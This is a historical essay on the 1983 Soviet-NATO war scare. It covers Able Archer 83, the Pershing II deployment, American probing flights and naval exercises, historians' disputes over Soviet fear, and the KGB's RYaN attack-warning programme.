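# The 1983 war scare and Able Archer 83: how reassurance failed between NATO and the Soviet Union

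## What happened in 1983 and what reassurance means

The 1983 war scare was a period of high Cold War tension when Soviet intelligence officers searched for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In most accounts, it reached its worst point in November 1983, when NATO, the Western military alliance, held an exercise called Able Archer 83. Headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness during the exercise. NATO was not planning an attack, but historians still disagree about whether any senior Soviet leaders thought it was. Their dispute bears on the practical problem of how a government that does not intend to attack can convince a rival of that.

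### From the SS-20 to the walkout

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed a new mobile missile, the SS-20, which could hit Bonn or London but not the United States. West European governments worried that an American president might hesitate to answer an attack that spared American cities. In December 1979 NATO ministers decided to offer talks on limiting such missiles and, if the talks failed, to station two American weapons in Western Europe from late 1983. These were the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile to be based in West Germany, and a slower, ground-launched cruise missile. Soviet leaders campaigned hard against the plan. The historian Simon Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that they had also assured their allies in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that they would stop it, so their credibility was at stake as well as their security.

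Ronald Reagan became US president in January 1981 and sped up a military build-up that Jimmy Carter had begun. That May the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB (the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service), addressed a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and instructed them to look for signs of it, in a programme known as RYaN. He succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982. At Brezhnev's funeral he met Vice President George H. W. Bush and Secretary of State George Shultz and said he wanted a businesslike dialogue.

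On 8 March 1983, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to a convention of evangelical Christians. On 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles with weapons on the ground and in space. Four days later, Andropov accused Reagan in *Pravda* of inventing new plans for unleashing a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, no Soviet leader since 1953 had told his own people that the world was so close to nuclear catastrophe.

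On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from New York to Seoul, and killed all 269 people aboard. Reagan called it an act of barbarism. The Soviet government acknowledged nothing until 6 September. On 9 September Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been on a spying mission. Fischer calls the press conference a cover-up from beginning to end. On 29 September the main Soviet newspapers printed a declaration by Andropov that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that the Reagan administration might change for the better. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, had chosen the word "completely" with care.

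Three days before the declaration appeared, Soviet early-warning satellites had reported a launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and his superiors accepted his judgement. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

On 22 October Reagan decided to invade Grenada, a Caribbean island where a communist-led coup had removed and then killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. US troops landed three days later. Miles writes that many people in the East, and some in the West, now doubted their assumptions about American restraint.

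Able Archer came next, though accounts differ on when it began. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University that campaigns for the release of government records, quotes a British intelligence report of March 1984 that dated the exercise to 2 to 11 November. The Archive published the passage after the State Department had removed related records from its official history. Gordon Barrass, who once served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, used the same dates. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), a letter in reply to Barrass, disputes them, citing a US Air Force after-action report, and Miles dates the scripted war to 7 to 11 November. The shorter span is better supported, since the after-action report comes from a unit that took part.

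The exercise ended before the first Pershing II arrived. The West German parliament, the Bundestag, approved the deployment on 22 November. The next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles, and in December Soviet negotiators let the parallel talks on long-range weapons lapse without setting a date to resume. Andropov died in February 1984.

### Deterrence, reassurance and the words around them

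A government deters a rival by convincing it that an attack would bring it more harm than gain. NATO governments defended the Pershing II as a deterrent, and Fischer notes that they valued it less for what it could destroy than as a sign of the American commitment to defend Western Europe. Reassurance means convincing a rival that it will not be attacked. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them that no one in Washington had any such intention.

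Deterrence and reassurance can work against each other. A missile that discourages an aggressor also alarms a government that had no plans to attack. Theorists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, so both may arm against a threat that neither intends. The European missiles are close to a textbook case. Soviet commanders presented the SS-20 as defensive and saw the Pershing II, in the phrase of the general who ran their missile defences, as a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". NATO governments saw the Pershing II as an answer to the SS-20. KGB headquarters told its officers that the Pershing II would need only four to six minutes to reach targets in the Soviet Union. Fischer adds that Soviet missiles could reach West Germany just as quickly, and that this got little attention in the Western debate about deployment.

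A state cannot escape the dilemma just by saying that it is peaceful, because a state planning an attack would say the same. In April 1983 Andropov wrote to Samantha Smith, a ten-year-old from Maine who had asked him whether he was going to vote for war, and assured her that he was not. He may have meant it, but a leader planning an attack could have sent the same letter. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile plans would find too expensive or too risky to imitate, so it tells a rival something about the intentions of the state that sends it.

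That same spring, Reagan accused Soviet leaders of breaking their moratorium on deploying SS-20s against Western Europe, and Andropov called him a liar. Reagan was technically wrong. But Fischer explains that the Soviet side had worded the pledge to suggest that all deployment would stop at once, while the small print exempted launchers already under construction. The pledge fell short as a signal because it required the Soviet military to give up very little, whereas freezing those launchers too would have required some sacrifice. The quarrel over the wording probably did more harm than the pledge did good.

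A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons or command before it can use them. Warsaw Pact analysts feared that American programmes would together make one possible. New and very accurate long-range missiles would destroy most Soviet launchers on the ground, and the space defences that Reagan had announced in March would stop the few missiles that survived. The defences and some of the missiles did not exist yet, so this fear was more about the years ahead than about that autumn.

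A state that pre-empts also strikes first, but it does so because it believes the other side is about to attack. The short flight time of the Pershing II made pre-emption tempting. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations a cable saying that early detection of an attack would give the Soviet Union time to take "retaliatory measures". Fischer infers that the planners had pre-emption in mind, because with trustworthy news of a coming attack it would have made sense to destroy the Pershings before launch. The cable does not settle whether he is right.

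An alert, or raised state of readiness, is hard to interpret from outside because forces go on alert both when they expect to be attacked and when they are about to attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, KGB headquarters cabled its West European stations on the night of 8 or 9 November that American bases had gone on alert. The bases had not done so. The cable listed possible explanations: a reaction to the recent bombing of the US Marine barracks in Lebanon, a coming army manoeuvre, or the beginning of a countdown to a surprise attack. The stations were to find out which was right.

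### What each side could see

Western governments did much of their arguing in public. Anyone could read in a newspaper about the protests against the missiles, the date of the Bundestag vote, and the wish of Reagan's closest ally, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, that he soften his tone. On 29 September, the day Andropov's declaration appeared, she told an audience in Washington that East and West had to go on sharing the same planet. She chose the occasion knowing that the press and the White House would notice.

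Openness of this kind produces a lot of material but little clarity. Sir Nicholas Henderson, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote in 1981 that he could not believe the Soviet authorities had any clear idea of what Reagan's people were up to. Shultz told Dobrynin that nobody outside the White House had had the chance to review the "evil empire" speech. Most of the cabinet did not know about the missile-defence plan in advance, and Shultz heard of it only hours before the broadcast. Officials in Moscow, whose own leaders spoke from agreed texts, could easily have taken both speeches for settled strategy. They drew a similar conclusion after the airliner was shot down. Reagan used the shootdown to press Congress for more defence money while his diplomats campaigned at the United Nations, and a secret memorandum to the Politburo that December described the whole affair as a provocation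 organised by American intelligence. The memorandum, which Russia released in 1992, is fair evidence that Soviet officials said much the same in private as in public.

The Warsaw Pact had better sources than newspapers, including Rainer Rupp, an agent of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, who worked inside NATO headquarters in Brussels. During Able Archer, Rupp reported that nothing pointed to preparations for war.

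Western observers could count aircraft and listen to radio traffic, but they could see very little of the people who made the decisions. Andropov, who was seriously ill, had not appeared in public since 18 August and missed even the 7 November celebration of the Bolshevik Revolution. Soviet officials' public statements could also be the opposite of what they thought. Ogarkov compared the United States to Nazi Germany in his speeches, but days after Reagan's missile-defence announcement he privately told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and perhaps a political one. Gelb did not publish the conversation until 1992.

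Good intercepts did not always help. US officials learned of the airliner's destruction within hours from American and Japanese intercepts. By the next day, analysts at the CIA and the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, had concluded that the Soviets probably did not know they were firing on a civilian aircraft. The administration continued to call it deliberate murder, so Soviet leaders, who privately insisted on their own version of events, heard an accusation that US analysts doubted.

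### Near-war, real fear, or no war scare

Some writers hold that the world came close to nuclear war by miscalculation. The best known is Nate Jones. The National Security Archive (2016) introduced his book on the exercise, *Able Archer 83*. Jones argues that Soviet leaders feared the exercise might be a real attack and were actively preparing for one. He relies mainly on a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advises the White House on intelligence. The Archive got the report declassified in 2015. The board concluded that Washington might have unintentionally put relations between the two powers "on a hair trigger". Gordievsky had earlier written that the world came nearer the abyss than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and popular histories by Marc Ambinder and Taylor Downing, both published in 2018, take the same view.

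Others accept that the Soviet fear was real but deny that it led to the brink of war. Barrass, the usual example, treats the autumn of 1983 as a time of great tension with lessons for handling other such periods, yet in his account the Soviet officers who monitored the exercise "did not flinch", because they knew what they were watching. Fischer also thinks the Soviet alarm of the early 1980s was sincere, but he does not find Able Archer comparable to the Cuban missile crisis and thinks it probably made a bigger impression in the White House than in the Kremlin. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence at the time, held a similar view. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that he did not think the Soviets were "crying wolf", though they may not have expected an imminent attack.

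The last reading is that there was no war scare. Miles holds it, as do the historian Mark Kramer, who titled his German article on the subject "The Non-Crisis", and Fritz Ermarth, the CIA's senior officer for Soviet affairs, who wrote the first full American estimate of the episode in 1984. Ermarth said the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". None of them denies that relations were dreadful, but they argue that Soviet leaders did not take the exercise for a disguised attack and never considered striking first. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, adds that those leaders stirred up much of the public fear to turn opinion against the new missiles. This reading overlaps with the middle position. Miles lists Barrass among his allies because the two largely agree on the narrow question of what Moscow made of Able Archer.

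### Why the sources sort the historians

Miles noticed that scholars who draw most on Eastern European archives most firmly reject the idea that war was close, while those who accept it rely on Western records. This is because the two kinds of record contain different information. An American intelligence file from November 1983 holds intercepted orders and reports of aircraft on alert, from which a reader can learn that a unit got ready but has to guess why. East German and Czechoslovak staff papers are briefings by officers whose job was to explain what NATO was doing, and those officers described it as a rehearsal.

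Gordievsky's evidence has its own slant. By his own account, KGB stations abroad had to report alarming information even when their officers did not believe it, so his telegrams would be full of alarm whatever Soviet leaders privately thought. Yet Miles traces most of the case for a near-war to four versions of Gordievsky's recollections, and finds that all but one of the documents in Jones's collection are Western. Reviewing Miles's work in *Article Review 1024*, Joseph Torigian (2021) concludes that even high-level American assessments can be wrong about another country's politics, and that historians should be warier of using them alone.

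The Eastern records have gaps too. Researchers have never had general access to the KGB's archives, and Miles himself calls the records of allied services an imperfect substitute. A Czechoslovak analyst's calm reports are only indirect evidence of what Andropov, ill in a Moscow hospital, believed.

The kind of source does not fully determine the conclusion. Gates and Ermarth worked from the same agency's files and disagreed. Some Soviet documents also do not fit the pattern. In February 1984 a colonel wrote in the General Staff's confidential journal that NATO's exercises of the previous year had come so close to combat conditions that training was difficult to distinguish from preparation for a large-scale attack. Officers write such things partly to keep their own side vigilant, so the article is weak evidence of panic, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that nobody on the Soviet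 side was worried.

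## What the United States and NATO did: the operational record

The United States and NATO intended nearly all their operations in the early 1980s to deter an attack or to train for one. But a government preparing a surprise strike would have done many of the same things, and American planners designed some of the operations to make Soviet commanders uneasy.

### Speeches, missile defence and the Pershing II

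In early 1981, by Fischer's account, the Politburo was cautiously optimistic that Reagan's language had been meant for the campaign and that he would be practical once diplomacy began. But in May, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and Andropov responded to a foreign policy address by Reagan with a pessimistic joint memorandum, which the Politburo adopted as the official view of American policy. Soviet officials still kept asking Washington for talks and a summit. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, later said their patience had left him "mind-boggled".

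Reagan's "evil empire" speech of March 1983 had a domestic purpose, to persuade evangelical ministers not to support a freeze on nuclear weapons. Fischer doubts that Reagan intended a major statement of foreign policy. Journalists treated it as one, partly because the phrase echoed the film *Star Wars*. Harsh words are weak evidence of what a government will do, since a leader can use them only to please an audience. The RAND analyst Harry Gelman judged Soviet propaganda far more extravagant than Reagan's rhetoric. The speeches alone would probably have done limited damage, but Soviet officials heard them while new American weapons were on the way.

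Reagan presented missile defence as an escape from the nuclear threat. Andropov's advisers urged him not to overreact to the announcement, but he called it a "bid to disarm the Soviet Union". Like the Warsaw Pact's analysts, he feared that a shield would help an American first strike succeed, and he thought the Americans might be able to build one. He had long admired their technology, and while he ran the KGB he once lost his temper on learning that Soviet laboratories could not match a small transmitter taken from an American agent.

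The Pershing II was a more pressing problem because it was nearly ready. NATO governments meant it chiefly as a pledge, but a conventional Soviet attack could have overrun its West German sites, so American commanders would have had to fire the missiles early in a war or lose them. The missiles were also accurate enough to destroy command bunkers and missile silos. According to a Soviet record described by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel in January 1983 that a Pershing would arrive in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America. He added that the person at the American button might be a drunken sergeant or a drug addict. He seems to have been worrying about an accident or a madman as much as about a planned attack, and NATO's assurances about its intentions did not address that worry.

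### Probing flights and fleet exercises

From mid-February 1981, a few weeks after Reagan took office, American aircraft began flying at the Soviet Union's borders. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on. William Schneider, a State Department official who saw the classified reports, recalled that a squadron would fly straight at Soviet airspace, Soviet units would go on alert, and the aircraft would turn away at the last minute. There might be several flights in a week and then none for several weeks, because the crews' superiors thought irregular timing was more unsettling. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, said that nobody wrote anything down, so that there would be no paper trail.

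The first flights had a fairly clear message. Soviet troops were exercising on the Polish border, and Washington wanted to discourage them from crushing the independent trade union Solidarity. In December 1981 the Polish government suppressed Solidarity itself by declaring martial law, but the wider programme of operations continued. Fischer writes that its planners cared less about signalling an intention than about keeping the Soviets guessing. They also wanted to find gaps in Soviet early warning, which would be useful to an attacker too.

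The United States had made such flights before. In the 1950s and 1960s it flew at least 10,000 reconnaissance missions along Soviet and Chinese borders, some of them to provoke radar operators into revealing their positions, and lost at least 30 aircraft. For Soviet officers in 1981, the new development was the return of this practice after a decade of détente.

The navy played a larger part. In March 1981 Reagan authorised it to exercise in waters near the Soviet Union where American warships had never gone. That August and September a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships, led by the carrier *Eisenhower*, passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain into the Norwegian Sea without the Soviet navy noticing. The ships kept radio silence, jammed radars, sent out false radar signals and eluded a satellite the Soviets had launched to find them. Navy fighters flew about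 1,600 kilometres from their carrier, roughly twice what most experts thought possible, to make a mock attack on Soviet reconnaissance planes refuelling in the air. A cruiser and three other ships then sailed into the Barents Sea and stayed for nine days near the Kola Peninsula, one of the most important Soviet military areas.

These exercises did much to deter the Soviet Union but nothing to reassure it, and their secrecy made that worse. The KGB had been reading American naval messages for years with cipher material from John Walker, a former US sailor. Some American admirals suspected this, and the fleet kept radio silence in 1981 partly to test their theory. Hiding the fleet would protect it in wartime, but it also closed a channel through which Soviet leaders could have seen that the navy's messages contained no orders to attack, and might have concluded that no attack was coming.

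In April and May 1983 the US Pacific Fleet held its largest exercise yet in the northwest Pacific, with forty ships, including three carrier groups. The fleet came within 720 kilometres of Kamchatka, whose port of Petropavlovsk was the only Soviet naval base with direct access to the open sea. American submarines and aircraft practised hunting in the protected waters where the Soviet Union kept its missile submarines, the part of its arsenal most likely to survive a first strike. The chief of naval operations told Congress that the Soviets were "naked as a jaybird" there and knew it. His remark fits the exercises' official purpose of answering larger and more menacing Soviet ones and showing that the navy would fight close to Soviet shores. But a Soviet admiral could just as well have concluded that the Americans were learning to destroy the submarines that guaranteed retaliation.

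During this exercise navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over Zelenny, a small Soviet-held island at the southern end of the Kuril chain, which Japan claims. Soviet diplomats protested. The staff of the US Joint Chiefs acknowledged that carrier aircraft "probably did pass over" the islands, but the State Department rejected the protest on the ground that the United States did not regard the territory as Soviet. Oleg Sokolov, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington, said he feared that the flight was meant to revive the territorial dispute, which neither government had pressed in the 1960s and 1970s. He was looking for a diplomatic motive behind what was probably just part of a naval exercise, and the legalistic American reply gave him some reason to think that he had found one. (The dates do not fit together. Fischer accepts 6 April for the flight, while the Archive puts the Soviet protest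 on 3 April.)

On 6 April the State Department reported that two Soviet aircraft had entered American airspace over Nunivak Island in Alaska, the first such flight by a Soviet bomber since 1969. According to the National Security Archive, Andropov gave a "shoot to kill" order against any aircraft that crossed into Soviet territory again. Five months later the Korean airliner crossed Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. The exercise may have made Soviet border defences more dangerous, although it was meant to make Soviet commanders more cautious.

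Thomas Johnson wrote in *American Cryptology During the Cold War*, a secret National Security Agency history that the agency has since declassified in large part, that the operations near Soviet borders "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". His account of American purposes agrees with what Schneider and others remembered. His evidence that the operations induced paranoia is harder to judge, because he may have relied partly on published accounts. Some of his notes for these years cite Dobrynin's memoirs and a 1997 magazine article on the war scare by John Prados.

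The timing of the flights is consistent with a link to Soviet fear but does not prove one. They began in February 1981. On 25 March, two months before his better-known speech on the same theme, Andropov told KGB officers not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Yet in February 1980, while Carter was still president, he had already told Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, that nuclear war was a real threat, and had complained that the Americans were seeking superiority. The flights probably strengthened a suspicion he already held.

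### Able Archer 83, step by step

Each autumn NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge, which ended with Able Archer. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) lists at least six exercises in the 1983 series. The largest was Reforger, which tested whether the United States could reinforce West Germany quickly. Over eight days, transport aircraft flew about 16,000 soldiers across the Atlantic in radio silence. Some 40,000 American, Dutch, German, British and Canadian troops took part in the series. Air force historians called Able Archer the culmination of Reforger. After troops in the field had practiced a conventional war, headquarters staffs used Able Archer to rehearse the shift to nuclear war.

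Twenty-seven observers attended Reforger under the confidence-building terms of the 1975 Helsinki accords. Those terms dealt with large troop manoeuvres, so they did not help with Able Archer, in which NATO moved messages and staff officers. The alliance still announced the exercise, as it did every year.

The script set "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, against "Blue", or NATO. In February 1983 Orange changed its leadership, and it resented Western gains in the Persian Gulf. Unrest grew in Eastern Europe. After Yugoslavia asked the West for economic and military help, Orange invaded it. The timetable below combines the summary that NATO's military headquarters gave to Jones with a National Security Archive account. In the exercise, Sir Peter Terry, the deputy supreme commander, played the supreme commander, NATO's top military officer in Europe.

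| November 1983 | Events in the script |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | Orange crosses the Finnish border |
| 4 | Orange invades Norway and opens hostilities in every region; Blue declares a general alert |
| 6 | Orange uses chemical weapons across the whole theatre |
| 7 | Exercise play begins; the supreme commander asks for political guidance on using nuclear weapons |
| 8 | In the morning he requests a limited strike on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries; approval comes that evening |
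| 9 | Blue strikes in the morning, but Orange keeps advancing; late in the day he requests a second round |
| 10 | Approval comes in the afternoon |
| 11 | Blue carries out the follow-on strikes in the morning and the exercise ends |

Small groups of officers in Washington and London, known as response cells, stood in for their governments, and the exercise's directing staff played the rest of the alliance. They took most of a day to approve each request. NATO was therefore rehearsing a slow, reluctant turn to nuclear weapons after days of losing a conventional war, not a surprise first strike. An eavesdropper who followed the whole exchange could have worked that out, but one who picked up only scattered messages about nuclear release might not have.

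A 17-page after-action report by the US Seventh Air Division, written on 1 December 1983, describes three days of mainly conventional play followed by two of nuclear warfare. The simulated raids included attacks on two Bulgarian airfields and on the Crimea, which was Soviet territory. Orange kept using chemical weapons, so staff moved to an alternate war headquarters in West Germany and worked in helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled US long-range bombers, had sent liaison officers to advise on B-52s, and several times people referred to B-52 missions as "strikes", a word with a nuclear meaning. The report calls this an obvious slip of the tongue and says participants mostly corrected it quickly. It also raises concern about what an outsider would infer from the presence of bomber staff in a nuclear exercise, and warns that a larger team in future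 would invite more speculation.

### What was new, and when the exercise began

Able Archer was held every year, which is the main reason for thinking it should have frightened nobody, but the British intelligence report of March 1984 listed several changes that made the 1983 version "of considerable interest to the Soviet authorities". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise quotes the report. NATO had substantially altered the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages down to subordinate units. Messages sent before the 1983 exercise also took imaginary forces from normal readiness through each alert phase, whereas in earlier years the players had started at General Alert, the highest stage, and stayed there.

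The last change was probably the most important for anyone listening. In previous years, Soviet intercept operators had heard NATO simulate a war already under way. Now they could hear it move from peace towards war, as it would before a real one. If they had learned to recognise the exercise by its old message formats, they could no longer rely on those either. All of this is inference from what NATO changed, and no published intercept log shows what Soviet operators understood.

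The 1990 PFIAB report describes the new emphasis on messages to subordinate units and the simulated climb through alert phases as "special wrinkles" that probably fuelled Soviet anxieties. Its wording is so close to the British text that the two are unlikely to be independent and may well be the same assessment.

Other changes made the exercise milder. The supreme commander decided beforehand to reduce the level of nuclear exchange, and NATO's historians say there was less nuclear play than in previous years because the scenario began at a low level of crisis. Both facts weaken the case that Able Archer 83 was unusually provocative, but only partly, because the low starting point was also why the exercise simulated an escalation.

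Sources disagree about when Able Archer 83 began. The British report gives 2 November. The air force, the PFIAB and Gregory Pedlow, then chief historian at NATO's military headquarters, give the 7th, while Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, gives the morning of the 3rd. Leonard Perroots was an American air force general who later ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, so his date is not a layman's mistake. Part of the confusion arises because the war in the exercise's script began days before the staff started playing it. The preliminary alert messages may explain more, because someone following NATO's communications could have put the start earlier than someone reading the schedule. In Jones and Barrass's exchange of letters, *War Scare* (2017), Gordon Barrass prefers 2 November because the Soviet General Staff had chosen that day to put some forces on higher alert.

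The start date affects the argument about Soviet behaviour. If the exercise began on the 2nd, the first Soviet alerts coincided with it and could have been a reaction to what operators heard. If it began on the 7th, some Soviet units were already on alert before it started, and their commanders were acting on what they expected.

Jones and Barrass also disagree over whether any troops took part. Jones cites an American master sergeant who remembered taking missiles out to dispersal sites in the woods around Ulm, and notes that more than 50 NATO officers had attended a course on the new release procedures in October. The PFIAB had heard of aircraft taxiing out of hangars with dummy warheads. Barrass replies that none of these accounts is dated to the exercise, and that nuclear units trained all year round. Any missiles near Ulm would have been older Pershings that could not reach the Soviet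 Union. He seems right about the dates, but he allows that headquarters may have used Able Archer to check units' readiness, possibly even having them load dummy bombs, which would mean the exercise was not quite confined to paper and radio.

### Did Washington keep its leaders out?

In March 1983, after Wintex, another large NATO war game, the US defence secretary's representatives complained that too few senior people in Washington had taken part. NATO's equipment also rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages the Pentagon sent to alliance headquarters. Exercise planners reading those findings would have wanted more senior participation that autumn.

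Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser that November, later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that someone, probably in the Defense Department, had warned that an exercise with real leaders in it could alarm the Russians, who already seemed anxious. McFarlane said he raised this with Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and they agreed that the exercise should have some "very obvious missing players", including the president, the vice president and the military chiefs. If so, leaving them out was a deliberate act of reassurance before the event.

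The claim has little support. Weinberger said he remembered nothing of the kind and added drily that McFarlane's memory was better than his in many instances. Pedlow wrote that NATO had never planned to involve national leaders, so there was nobody to withdraw. Documents obtained by the Archive mention only a small cell from the Joint Chiefs. McFarlane may have confused Able Archer with another exercise, or remembered a conversation that changed nothing. Even if he was right, the gesture was weak, because the leaders' absence could have meant something to Moscow only if it knew they were supposed to attend.

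On 8 December Colin Powell, then Weinberger's military assistant, warned in a memorandum that a coming worldwide nuclear exercise, Night Train 84, might look like an intent to use nuclear weapons. Jones found no similar memorandum about Able Archer. Weinberger told Oberdorfer that a routine North Korean exercise had once alarmed him. Everybody knew it was an annual event, he said, but he kept asking what would happen if this time it was something else.

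### Letters, grain and a talk with the ambassador

Reagan also made friendly gestures, some of them early in his presidency. In April 1981, while recovering from an attempt on his life, he wrote to Brezhnev by hand and asked whether ideology was keeping their two governments from the everyday concerns of their peoples. The same month he lifted the embargo on grain sales that Carter had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 15 February 1983 Shultz brought Dobrynin to the White House for Reagan's first long conversation with a Soviet official as president. Reagan asked Dobrynin to help a group of Pentecostal Christians who had been living in the US embassy in Moscow since 1978. Soviet officials let them emigrate over the following months, and Reagan kept his promise not to boast about it.

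Lifting the grain embargo required the United States to give up nothing of military value. American farmers had hated the embargo and Reagan had promised during the campaign to end it, so a president with hostile plans would have lifted it too. His letter was private and committed him to nothing. The talk with Dobrynin was better, because each side did something small and kept its word, but it concerned a few families, not missiles. Two days later, KGB headquarters sent its stations the cable about the Pershing II and early warning. Nothing suggests that the cable was a reply to the meeting, and little that Reagan had said there would have given headquarters a reason to hold it back. The missiles were still due at the end of the year. Reagan gave the "evil empire" speech three weeks after the meeting and announced his missile defence plan two weeks after that.

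The gestures and the operations also reached different people. A letter went to one elderly leader and his foreign policy staff, while the probing flights reached radar crews, air defence commanders and the General Staff week after week. Few American diplomats knew about the flights, so most could neither explain them nor offer to stop them. Such an offer might have carried some weight, since it would have meant giving up operations that the navy and air force valued.

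A gesture of this size may not have mattered to Andropov, given how he had talked to Wolf in 1980. But the Politburo's hopes in early 1981 suggest that other Soviet leaders were still waiting to be convinced. Reassuring them would have required some predictability, but the United States was running a secret programme meant to keep them guessing.

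## How the Soviet warning programme RYaN worked: the KGB and Stasi files

While American planners tried to keep Soviet commanders guessing, the KGB ran RYaN, a programme to detect Western preparations for a nuclear attack. Its officers abroad watched for signs of these preparations and cabled them to Moscow. Researchers meanwhile tried to build a computer system that could assess many signs at once. In 1983 some stations were already reporting, but the computer system was unfinished. Much of the disagreement about RYaN's part in the war scare comes from treating the reporting and the computer system as the same thing.

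### From a research task to a standing order

The KGB began work on new methods of early warning before Reagan took office. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, which draws heavily on Stasi records, traces this work to 1979, when the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate asked a research institute inside the service to develop such methods. He suggests the request may have had more to do with the Carter administration's plans for limited nuclear strikes than with Reagan. In early 1981 the directorate used a computer program to estimate what Soviet theorists called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of strength between the two blocs. It concluded, in Fischer's summary, that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

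On 25 March 1981 Andropov told KGB officers why intelligence mattered so much in a nuclear war. An attacker would try to disable as many vital targets as possible with one strike, he said, so the side that better understood the other's preparations would gain the advantage long before any missile landed. On 25 May, with Brezhnev present, he repeated that the main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations. He added that officers had to supply concrete details, rather than a general picture of Western military activity, so that Moscow could work out what the enemy was really doing. The service also had to look at its analytical work "from a new angle".

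The National Security Archive published extracts from both speeches, which it obtained from Ukrainian KGB files. They confirm that the May meeting took place and that Andropov gave the order Gordievsky had described. However, the May text mentions neither the name RYaN nor joint work with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, both of which were in Gordievsky's account. The conference also dealt with much besides nuclear attack. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated Stasi files with commentaries, cites a KGB officer who told the East Germans that the new rule was to "allow no surprises", and that it covered spies, terrorists, the economy and the construction industry. The task was not entirely new. Miles notes that Andropov's report on the KGB's work in 1980 had already named the "timely detection" of an attack as its principal activity.

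According to Gordievsky, KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some Third World countries received their first RYaN requirements in November 1981. In January 1982 headquarters told them to give the programme a high priority in their annual plans, and in March it sent the officer who coordinated requirements in Moscow to oversee collection in Washington. The allied services followed slowly. Their chiefs agreed on recommendations for early warning in May 1982, but Colom Piella finds no mention of RYaN by name in the Stasi's dealings with the KGB until January 1983.

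### Parking lots, blood banks and missile depots

On 17 February 1983 KGB headquarters sent the heads of its stations a directive on RYaN, addressed to each by name. Gordievsky later published the London copy. Its first page has appeared in facsimile and the rest only in English translation, but Schaefer and colleagues point to Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and East German records that help substantiate the directive.

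Stations were to keep a "continual watch" for signs that the West had decided to use nuclear weapons or was making immediate preparations to do so. An attachment described the American alert levels and stated that the West would need substantial time to prepare after deciding to attack. RYaN depended on this assumption, because officers could detect an attack in advance only if it took time to prepare. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, was less confident. He told Wolf in October 1983 that strategic weapons could be used in less than 24 hours, so the job was to detect an attack while the West was still deciding on it.

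The directive set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. By June or September 1983, depending on the task, officers were to find out where government leaders would go in a war, what shelters existed, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Many of these tasks would have established what was normal, such as the usual stock of blood, so that officers could spot changes. Two tasks started at once, requiring stations to watch the government offices and counter-intelligence services that would be involved in a nuclear war and report on them at least every two weeks.

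The KGB later expanded the list into a catalogue covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Miles describes the November 1984 version. In Washington, officers were to note when secretaries arrived for work, whether official car parks were unusually full, and whether officials left dinners and balls abruptly and all at once. Military signs included heavier maintenance of long-range missiles and the issue of protective suits to troops. Other signs were embassies destroying their papers and civil authorities dispersing blood banks, moving government records into hardened archives or closing museums to evacuate their collections. The catalogue also included the mass slaughter of livestock and large transfers of money to neutral countries such as Switzerland.

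Some of these signs reflect how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for war. Analysts call this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival shares one's own view of the situation. The East German leadership was building bunkers for its elite and practising evacuation, and the Stasi told its officers to watch for prominent Westerners moving their families into secure accommodation. In his commentary on the Stasi files, Fischer suspects that the KGB's researchers had little experience of early warning and fell back on the lessons of Hitler's invasion in 1941, when an attacker had to spend months moving armies and stockpiling supplies.

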